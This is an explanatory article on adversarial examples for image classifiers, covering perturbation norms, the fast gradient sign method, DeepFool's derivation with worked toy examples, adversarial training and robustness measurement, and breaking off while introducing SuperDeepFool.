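# Adversarial examples from DeepFool to recolouring: how small and natural-looking image changes expose the failures of neural networks

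## What an adversarial example is and how its size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a neural network misclassifies it, while a person would still give it the original label. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added an invisibly faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network that had labelled the original correctly, labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with high confidence. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. More than a decade of work has reduced the problem without removing it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

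Some attacks on image classifiers search for the smallest change to the pixels that alters the label. The standard example is DeepFool, an algorithm from 2015. Other attacks change the picture a great deal but are designed to keep it looking natural. ColorFool, for example, recolours parts of it.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each number gives the brightness of one pixel, or in a colour image the amount of red, green or blue in it, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Three collections of labelled images recur throughout the research. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels each, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains more than 14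 million photographs, and attacks usually target networks that sort such photographs into 1,000 classes. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers. ImageNet is so large that most attack papers test on only part of it, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field.

The network processes this list layer by layer to compute a score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. Finally, the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. It keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes the label.

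An imaginary two-pixel image with two classes illustrates the remaining parts. The pixels have brightnesses a and b, the "cat" score is 2a + b, and the "dog" score is a + 3b. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the cat score is 1.4 and the dog score is 1.2. The softmax converts these scores to 55% for cat and 45% for dog, so the label is "cat". The two scores are equal along the line a = 2b. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two highest class scores tie and a tiny step can change the label. In a real network, the boundary is a surface, usually curved, in a space with thousands of dimensions.

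The gradient of a score with respect to the pixels has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the score rises when that value rises and the others stay fixed. For the cat score above, the gradient is (2, 1), and for the dog score it is (1, 3). The difference, (1, −2), shows how the cat's lead changes. Brightening the first pixel widens the lead, and brightening the second narrows it twice as fast. In this toy case the gradient is the same for every image. In a deep network it varies from image to image, but finding it takes little computation, because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can compute it too. An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image, the reverse of what happens in training.

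### Four ways to measure a perturbation

The perturbation r is the altered image minus the original, value by value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the usual family of size measures, the p-norms:

‖r‖ₚ = (|r₁|ᵖ + |r₂|ᵖ + … + |rₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change dominates the others, and the limit, ℓ∞, is the size of the largest single change. Researchers list ℓ0, the number of changed values, with the others, although the formula does not cover it.

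If three pixels of an MNIST digit change by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, the Euclidean length of the change is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3. A change of the same length spread evenly over all 784 pixels alters each one by about 0.0107.

| Norm | What it measures | Three pixels changed | All 784 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed values | 3 | 784 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.5 | 8.4 |
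| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.2 | 0.0107 |

The two perturbations are the same size under ℓ2. On a screen, the first appears as three grey specks, while the second shifts each pixel by fewer than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The choice of norm therefore decides what kind of change counts as small. In *AttackBench*, a large comparison of attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe the changes as sparse under ℓ0 and increasingly dense towards ℓ∞. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under ℓ0 if any of its three colour values changes, while others count each value separately, so ℓ0 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

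None of these measures matches human perception, as Carlini and Wagner note. Brightening a whole ImageNet photograph by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 perturbation of almost 39, which is very large for this literature, yet the picture still shows the same thing. A restricted attack keeps the perturbation small under a chosen norm, while an unrestricted attack has no such limit. An unrestricted attack is called semantic if it changes a meaningful property of the image, such as colour, while trying to preserve what the image shows. Recolouring is the semantic attack that changes only colours.

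### The smallest change, or any change within a budget

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define an adversarial perturbation as the smallest one that changes the label. Writing k(x) for the label that the network predicts for image x, the minimum-norm problem is:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

A practical attack also has to keep every value of x + r between 0 and 1, or the result would not be an image. The fixed-budget problem starts from the other end. The attacker picks a size ε in advance and looks for any r that satisfies both conditions:

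k(x + r) ≠ y and ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label. The minimum-norm problem can also use y in place of k(x), as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) do in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The two versions differ only on images that the network already gets wrong, where the smallest change is zero in the version with y.

In the two-pixel example, the cat leads by 0.2. Under ℓ0, the smallest attack changes one pixel, for instance by brightening the second by slightly more than 0.1. Under ℓ∞, the smallest attack changes both, darkening the first and brightening the second by about 0.067 each. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.05 under ℓ∞ fails because it can cut the lead by at most 0.05 × (1 + 2) = 0.15. With ε = 0.1 it succeeds easily, and it need not stop at the boundary.

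Cinà and colleagues describe a trade-off between the network's confidence in its mistake and the size of the perturbation. A more confident mistake requires a larger perturbation, while shrinking the perturbation leaves an image that the network only barely misclassifies. Such an image is fragile for an attacker, because a slight shift of the decision threshold undoes the mistake. The smallest perturbation is more informative for measuring a network, since it gives each image a distance to the nearest error. These distances can be used to calculate the robust accuracy at every budget, which is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when an attack of that size is allowed. The resulting figure is optimistic, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, and the perturbation it does find may not be the smallest.

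Both problems come in an untargeted form, where any wrong label will do, and a targeted form, where the attacker wants a particular one.

### Spam, malware and ostriches

The historical review *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces evasion to before deep learning. Spammers were misspelling words to get past filters in the early 2000s, and by 2010 researchers knew that such tricks worked against linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, a reposting of work from 2013) used gradients to extend the attack to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. It described a fixed-budget attack, which lowers the classifier's "malicious" score as far as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF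 file got it past a linear classifier almost every time. The attack also made a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7, though anyone could see the changes.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the finding that gave the field its name. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they posed the minimum-norm problem under ℓ2 for deep image classifiers and solved it approximately with a general-purpose optimiser. The resulting changes were far too small to notice, yet they made AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different pictures. This was hard to reconcile with the same networks' accuracy on new, unaltered images, and researchers first guessed that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep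 networks, or overfitting.

### The fast gradient sign method and the linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite cause: the networks are too linear. The idea led them to an attack that needs a single gradient. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training drives down, which is large when a network with weights θ gives the correct class y a low probability. The fast gradient sign method sets

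x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The sign of the gradient at each pixel value indicates whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The method keeps only these signs and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The perturbation therefore has an ℓ∞ size of ε, and every value changes by the maximum this size allows. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers.

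The reasoning behind it starts with a linear score, w·x, in which each input value has a weight. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by w·r. If no entry of r may exceed ε in magnitude, the largest increase comes from r = ε · sign(w), because every entry then raises the score. With n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the score rises by εmn. The rise therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the limit ε on each pixel stays the same.

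If ε is 0.01, a change no one would notice, and every weight has magnitude 0.1, each pixel contributes 0.001 to the score. The last column below gives the typical effect of changes of the same size but with random signs. These mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of n.

| Input | Values (n) | Rise with aligned signs | Typical change with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
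| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 3.07 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 150.5 | 0.39 |

If the correct class leads by 2, the aligned perturbation changes the classification of the other two images but not of the MNIST digit. Random noise of the same strength changes none of them, which is why camera noise does not routinely cause misclassification. The table assumes that weights stay the same size as images grow. If weights shrank in proportion to the number of inputs, the rise would not grow with image size.

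The argument is exact for linear classifiers, and an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supports it. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after the attack with ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 allows each pixel to change by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is quite visible. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that people can still read the digits easily because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper.

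It is less clear whether the argument carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε step by step for one digit and found that the class scores changed almost linearly over long stretches. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that the space of images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), a more exact test, counted the regions between an image and its adversarial version and found many, with more in the attack's direction than in random directions. This refutes the strict premise that the network is linear around the image. The attack still succeeds, so the gradient at the starting point evidently remains a good guide across many regions. Newer accounts propose other causes. Salvatore and colleagues point to the vast share of image space that a network confidently assigns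 to each class, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to interference between features when a network represents more of them than it has neurons.

Carlini and Wagner stress that the method was built for speed. It takes one step of fixed size, which seldom produces the smallest perturbation, so it is of limited use for measurement.

### What the attacker knows, and training against attacks

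An attack that computes the network's gradients is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the label the network outputs, or perhaps its probabilities. An image made to fool one network can also fool another, which is called transfer. Black-box attackers can therefore train a substitute network, use its gradients to make an adversarial image, and submit that image to the real target. Biggio and colleagues had already done this with their PDF detector, and a substitute trained on only 100 files worked nearly as well as full knowledge of the target. According to the linear argument, transfer happens because networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights also lines up with those of the others.

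The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples made against it, with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried it first, but their optimiser was too slow for regular use. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to produce new examples throughout training, and they weighted the losses on clean and attacked images equally. The maxout network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

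Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea down as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed r of J(θ, x + r, y) ]

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" treats robust training as two nested problems. The inner problem is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer one is ordinary training on the images the attack finds. The fast gradient sign method solves the inner problem crudely, in one step. The paper replaces it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. The best networks kept an accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest white-box attacks tested, and above 95% and 64% against black-box transfer attacks.

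A network made more resistant in this way is called robust. The standard test for CIFAR-10 allows an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, or about 0.03. An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified 94.78% of clean images correctly and none under that attack. The most robust network in Bunzel's (2026) *VanillaBench* catalogue reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. But Bunzel found that CIFAR-10 networks trained for this test were, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

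## DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

In 2015 nobody had a good way to solve the minimum-norm problem for a large network. Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser took seconds per image even on small networks, and the fast gradient sign method was too crude to find the smallest perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to find small perturbations quickly. It treats the network's decision boundaries as flat, because an exact formula then gives the smallest perturbation. It applies that perturbation to the image and repeats the calculation from the new position.

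### One flat boundary

Take a classifier with two classes and a single score, f(x) = w·x + b. It assigns one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary is the set where f(x) = 0, which is a line for a two-pixel image and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line, for a larger one. A perturbation r takes the image x₀ to the boundary if

w·r = −f(x₀)

Many perturbations satisfy this equation. The size of w·r can never exceed ‖w‖₂ · ‖r‖₂, so each of them must have a length of at least |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖₂. Only a perturbation parallel to w reaches this minimum:

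r* = −(f(x₀) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

DeepFool moves the image to the boundary at a right angle. The distance is the score divided by its steepness, so an image is easy to attack if the score only narrowly favours its label or changes quickly as the pixels change.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, "cat" leads "dog" by 0.2, and the gradient of that lead is (1, −2), which has length √5, or about 2.24. The boundary is therefore 0.2 / 2.24 ≈ 0.089 away. The step −(0.2 / 5) · (1, −2) = (−0.04, 0.08) moves the image from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.56, 0.28), which is on the boundary a = 2b.

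### A curved boundary

In a deep network the slope varies from place to place, so one projection seldom lands on the boundary. DeepFool replaces w with the gradient at the current image and repeats:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − (f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²) · ∇f(xᵢ)

In each round, the algorithm computes the score and its gradient at the current image. It then treats the score as linear, with that gradient, and projects the image onto the boundary this linear score would have. If the label has changed, the algorithm stops. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

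Suppose the cat's lead in a two-pixel image is a² + b − 0.5, so the boundary is a curve, and the image starts at (0.5, 0.75).

| Steps taken | Image | Cat's lead | Gradient of the lead | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.75) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.0625 | (0.5, 1) | (−0.025, −0.05) |
| 2 | (0.225, 0.45) | 0.000625 | (0.45, 1) | (−0.0002, −0.0005) |
| 3 | (0.2248, 0.4495) | 0.00000005 | | |

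The first step cuts the lead to an eighth of its original size, and the second cuts it to one eight-hundredth. After three steps, the image is effectively on the boundary.

### Many classes

An ordinary classifier has a score for every class, and the image can leave its current label in as many directions as there are rivals. For each rival class k, DeepFool needs two quantities. The gap gₖ is the score of the current label minus the score of class k. The gradient difference wₖ is the gradient of the score of class k minus the gradient of the current label's score, so it points in the direction that closes the gap fastest. The two-class formula then gives the distance to the boundary with class k:

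dₖ = gₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂

If the scores are linear, each rival contributes one hyperplane. Together the hyperplanes enclose the region in which the current label wins, a convex polyhedron with flat faces. The shortest way out leads through the nearest face. DeepFool therefore computes dₖ for every rival, picks the rival with the smallest value, and takes the step

r = (gₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂²) · wₖ

For example, an image might have two rival classes, A and B. Class A's score trails the current label's by 3, with a gradient difference of (3, 4), and class B's trails by 2, with a gradient difference of (1, 1).

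| Rival | Gap | Gradient difference | Its length | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

B is the second most likely label, but A's boundary is less than half as far away because the gap to A closes much faster. The step is (3 / 25) · (3, 4) = (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6. It reduces A's gap by 3 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.48 = 3, to zero. B's gap shrinks by only 0.84, leaving 1.16. An attack that pushed the image towards B would need a perturbation more than twice as long.

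In a real network the faces are curved, so DeepFool approximates them with a polyhedron that it rebuilds at every step from new scores and gradients. The nearest rival class may change between steps. The gaps are always relative to the original image's label, and the search ends as soon as any other label has the highest score. Each step needs a gradient for every class considered, which would mean 1,000 gradients for an ImageNet network. The CleverHans software library, described in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), lets the user limit the number of classes. This saves time but can miss the nearest boundary. If the user considered only the runner-up in the example above, DeepFool would report a distance of 1.41 instead of the true 0.6.

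DeepFool is also an untargeted attack, as Papernot and colleagues point out, because it chooses the nearest rival class. An image that the network already misclassifies needs separate treatment. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that pushing such an image over the nearest boundary may correct the mistake.

### Getting across, and measuring with other norms

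In the curved example, the cat's lead shrinks at every step but never turns negative, so the image approaches the boundary without crossing it and the label stays "cat". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that this happens often, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. After two steps in the curved example, the total perturbation is (−0.275, −0.3). Multiplying it by 1.02 moves the image to (0.2195, 0.444), where "dog" leads by about 0.008. In the example with classes A and B, the same factor lengthens the step from 0.6 to 0.612 and gives A a lead of 0.06.

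The published algorithm has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but users can clip them afterwards. Clipping undoes part of the perturbation, so it can restore the original label.

The derivation carries over to other norms with one change. If the attacker measures the perturbation with the p-norm, the distance to a flat boundary is the gap divided by the q-norm of the gradient difference, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ2, q is also 2. For ℓ∞, q is 1, and the step becomes

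r = (gₖ / ‖wₖ‖₁) · sign(wₖ)

For ℓ1 the cheapest step changes only the pixel value with the largest entry in the gradient difference. The three norms give different steps in the example with classes A and B:

| Norm | Distance to A | Distance to B | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3 / 4 = 0.75 | 2 / 1 = 2 | (0, 0.75) |
| ℓ2 | 3 / 5 = 0.6 | 2 / 1.41 = 1.41 | (0.36, 0.48) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 / 7 = 0.43 | 2 / 2 = 1 | (0.43, 0.43) |

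Class A is nearest under all three norms here, but the nearest class can depend on the norm. A third rival with a gap of 3.2 and a gradient difference of (0, 5) would be 0.64 away under every norm, which is farther than A under ℓ2 but nearer than A under ℓ1.

Like the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool's ℓ∞ step uses only the signs of a gradient. For a linear classifier with two classes, both methods move the image in the same direction. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker sets the length of the step, ε, by hand, while DeepFool calculates it from the gap and corrects it in later rounds.

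### Newton's method, and why there is no guarantee

With a single pixel, the two-class update reduces to x − f(x) / f′(x), which is Newton's method for finding a point where a function equals zero. With many pixels, f(x) = 0 is one equation in thousands of unknowns and has infinitely many solutions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that their two-class algorithm is the version of Newton's method for such equations, called the normal flow method. Each round takes the shortest step that solves the linearised equation, as *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010) sets out in general form.

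Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, analyse this family of methods and derive the same steps for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Near a solution, each round roughly squares the remaining error, which explains why the lead collapses suddenly in the curved example. Far from a solution, full Newton steps may fail, so Polyak and Tremba shorten them. The most important limitation for DeepFool, which they also state, is that the method finds one of many solutions, not necessarily the closest to the starting point. They leave the search for the closest solution to future research.

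The curved example has this defect. DeepFool reaches the boundary near (0.225, 0.449), with a total perturbation of length 0.408. The nearest boundary point is about (0.298, 0.411), only 0.394 away. The first step followed the slope at the original image, (1, 1), but the shortest path has to meet the boundary at a right angle, and the slope there is about (0.6, 1). Later steps cannot repair the error, because each one is chosen to reach the boundary by the shortest way from the current image, regardless of where the original was. Computer scientists call such a search greedy. The perturbation is about 3% longer than necessary in this example, but the excess can be far larger on modern networks, as Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found in *SuperDeepFool*.

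Because DeepFool's search is greedy, it can also move towards a class whose boundary isn't the nearest. DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class's boundary using the slope of the classifier's scores at the current image. If a boundary bends towards the image farther out, this linear estimate is too large, and DeepFool may step towards a different boundary.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the two-class version of DeepFool converges to a point on the boundary if the boundary is close enough, the gradient never becomes too small, and the gradient changes smoothly. The theorem does not guarantee that this point is the nearest. It also does not strictly cover networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, because the gradient of such a network jumps from one linear region to the next.

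For ReLU networks, the smallest successful perturbation can sometimes be computed exactly. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, compare an image's distance to the edge of the linear region that contains it with its distance to the nearest decision boundary predicted by that region's linear formula. If the predicted boundary is closer, the network is linear all the way there, and a single projection gives the true minimum. If the edge is closer, the distance to it is still a guaranteed lower limit on the size of any successful perturbation. In normally trained networks, the linear regions are so small that this limit is almost useless. Croce and colleagues therefore trained networks to have larger regions, and on some datasets they could then compute the exact minimum for as many as 99% of test images.

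No fast algorithm is likely to find the smallest adversarial change for every network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, review earlier proofs that finding the exact minimum for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They add that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the ℓ1 minimum to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Exact methods exist, but one of them, Reluplex, could take a few hours to check one example on a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. DeepFool doesn't guarantee that it will find the minimum, but it takes less than a second on networks with 150,528 inputs.

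### Sizes and running times in 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks, two each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averaged the result over the test images:

ρ = average of ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

A ρ of 0.01 means that the perturbation is typically a hundredth as long as the image. The DeepFool paper compares its method with Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser and the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method needs a value for ε, so the paper uses the smallest one that makes the network misclassify 90% of the images. The table gives ρ and the computing time per image.

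| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20, 110 ms | 1.0, 20 ms | 0.25, over 4 s |
| Fully connected network (MNIST) | 0.11, 50 ms | 0.39, 10 ms | 0.12, over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023, 1,100 ms | 0.12, 180 ms | 0.024, over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030, 220 ms | 0.13, 50 ms | 0.039, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027, 510 ms | 0.035, 50 ms | not reported |
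| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019, 800 ms | 0.047, 80 ms | not reported |

DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller than those of the older optimiser, and it found them at least 30 times faster. The fast gradient sign method was four to ten times faster than DeepFool, but its perturbations were much larger. For GoogLeNet they were about 25 times as long as DeepFool's, and for LeNet on MNIST they were as long as the digit image. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later reported fewer than four for state-of-the-art classifiers, so treating the boundaries as flat still moves an image across one quickly.

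The comparison somewhat overstates DeepFool's advantage. The fast gradient sign method limits the largest single change, so measuring its perturbations in ℓ2 disadvantages it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests with the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and measured both attacks under ℓ∞. The fast gradient sign perturbations were then about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with three to five times under ℓ2. The fast gradient sign method also had to use the same ε for every image, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. Finding the smallest sufficient ε for each image would have narrowed the difference further, because part of DeepFool's advantage comes from fitting the length of the perturbation to the image.

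The GoogLeNet figure corresponds to a tiny change in the image. An ImageNet photograph in which every colour value is 0.5 has a length of about 194, so a perturbation with a ρ of 0.0019 has a length of about 0.37. Spread evenly over all the values, it would change each by 0.00095, a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, and saving the picture would round it away. Actual perturbations are uneven and partly survive, but rounding is still a practical problem for attacks this precise. Carlini and Wagner observe that most earlier work had ignored it, and they round their own adversarial images before counting an attack as successful.

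The distances also shrink sharply from MNIST to ImageNet, as expected from the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the weights and the gap stay the same size, the distance to the boundary is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, and the length of the image is proportional to that square root, so ρ is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. ImageNet images have 192 times as many values as MNIST images, and ρ was 40 to 105 times smaller. This is weak support at best, because the networks, the kinds of images and the number of classes also differed.

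### Training on DeepFool images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used DeepFool to make networks more robust. They fine-tuned the four already trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes over the training images, at half the previous learning rate. They trained one copy of each network only on DeepFool images, a second only on fast gradient sign images, and a third on the original images. All the images kept their correct labels.

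The DeepFool images raised robustness, as DeepFool itself measured it, by about 50% for the MNIST networks and about 40% for Network in Network. The improvement was clear after a single pass. The fast gradient sign images, to the surprise of the researchers, could make a network less robust than before. The two kinds of images also had opposite effects on the error rate for ordinary test pictures:

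| Network | After original pictures | After DeepFool images | After fast gradient sign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected network (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The researchers suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too large. They tested this by fine-tuning a network on DeepFool images whose perturbations they had multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, which changed the size of each perturbation but not its direction. The larger the factor, the less robust the network became. The likely reason is that larger perturbations can make the training labels wrong. For example, DeepFool's perturbation makes the network classify a handwritten 1 as a 7 while it still looks like a 1. As the perturbation grows, the digit starts to look like a real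 7, but the training set still labels it "1".

This explanation fits MNIST well, where a few strokes separate one digit from another, but it doesn't show that training on larger perturbations is harmful in general. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on fast gradient sign images with an ε of 0.25, and its error on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the set-up, because Goodfellow and colleagues had modified the training loss. Goodfellow's network was also trained on clean images and freshly attacked ones throughout, whereas the fine-tuned networks were trained only on attacked images, and on the same ones in all five passes.

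Later practice also suggests that perturbation size was not the main problem. DeepFool's average ℓ∞ perturbation for the two CIFAR-10 networks was 0.008 and 0.015 of the largest value in the image. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is roughly two to four times those averages, yet adversarial training at that budget produces the most robust networks known for that test. Training perturbations probably need to be small enough that the correct label still applies, and the attack must adapt to the network as it learns.

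### Why a weak attack misleads

Every minimum-norm attack gives only an upper bound on the true distance, as Scionis and colleagues note, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. This matters most when the error differs between networks, because it can then reverse their ranking. Suppose the true distances for two networks are 0.5 and 0.4, and a weak attack finds 0.55 for the first and 0.8 for the second. A tester would wrongly conclude that the second network is more robust.

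Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues produced such a case when they fine-tuned Network in Network on fast gradient sign images again, this time at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. They measured its robustness after each pass with both attacks, and the fast gradient sign method showed much more improvement than DeepFool did. The network had become less robust after the first pass, but only DeepFool detected this.

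*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) offers an explanation for such results. A network trained on a one-step attack can lower its training loss either by becoming truly robust or by changing so that the gradient at the original image no longer indicates where the loss is high. In the second case, called gradient masking, the attack produces poor adversarial examples that even undefended networks classify easily, so the trained network gets an excellent score when tested with the same attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a simple check, which is to switch to a stronger attack and see whether accuracy drops much. A truly robust network's accuracy should not.

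Carlini and Wagner showed that a defence can look much stronger than it is. Defensive distillation trains a first network with a softened softmax, then uses its output probabilities as the labels for a second network of the same design. In early tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which found adversarial examples for every image tested, including those the earlier attacks had missed. A bug in an attack's code can also make a network look robust, so Papernot and colleagues urge researchers to use shared implementations of attacks and to report the version and settings.

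The same caution applies to DeepFool's own fine-tuning results, because DeepFool both produced the training images and measured the outcome. It is more reliable than a one-step attack because it recomputes the gradients at each step, but it still depends on them. If a network's gradients are unhelpful, DeepFool can step far in the wrong direction or fail to find an adversarial example.

Researchers nevertheless adopted it widely as a measuring tool. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used it to track the distance between images and the boundary during training. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while the network's error rate on test images was still falling. Adversarial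 training largely prevented this decline. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary. Because DeepFool gives upper bounds, the true distances at the end of training were no larger than the small ones it measured. The downward trend is less certain, since DeepFool's error may have changed as the network learned. DeepFool was still in use in 2026, when *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) applied it to measure the worst-case robustness of ten-class networks with several defences, including JPEG compression and adversarial training.

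## SuperDeepFool: how far DeepFool's answer is from the true minimum

A tester can judge a perturbation without knowing the true minimum, because the smallest ℓ2 perturbation has two properties that are easy to check:

- It ends exactly on the decision boundary. If it went further, a slightly shorter perturbation in the same direction would also change the label.
- It is perpendicular to the boundary at that point. If it arrived at a slant, moving its end point along the boundary would bring that point closer to the original image.

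Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked DeepFool's perturbations for both properties and found that they often had neither. They then added one step to the algorithm to correct the perturbation's direction and named the result SuperDeepFool.

The slant is easy to measure because the gradient difference w, computed at a point on the boundary, is perpendicular to the boundary there. The angle θ between the perturbation r and w satisfies

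cos θ = r·w / (‖r‖₂ · ‖w‖₂)

A cosine of 1 means the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, and a cosine near 0 means it is nearly parallel to the boundary. The rule assumes that the boundary is smooth at that point and that no pixel has reached its limit of 0 or 1.

### A boundary that DeepFool overshoots

Suppose an image has two pixel values, a and b, and a two-class score f(a, b) = 2 − a − b². The image starts at (0, 1), where the score is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the pixel values may leave the range from 0 to 1. The boundary is the curve a = 2 − b², and its nearest point to the image is about (0.134, 1.366), at a distance of 0.390.

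DeepFool starts from the gradient at the image, (−1, −2). It divides the score by the squared length of the gradient, 5, and steps by (0.2, 0.4) to (0.2, 1.4). The score there is −0.16, so the label has changed and the search stops after one step. The perturbation is 0.447 long, about 15% more than necessary, even before DeepFool adds its final 2%. In the curved example of the previous section, DeepFool approached the boundary without crossing it. Here the score falls more steeply along the step than it does at the image, so the step is too long.

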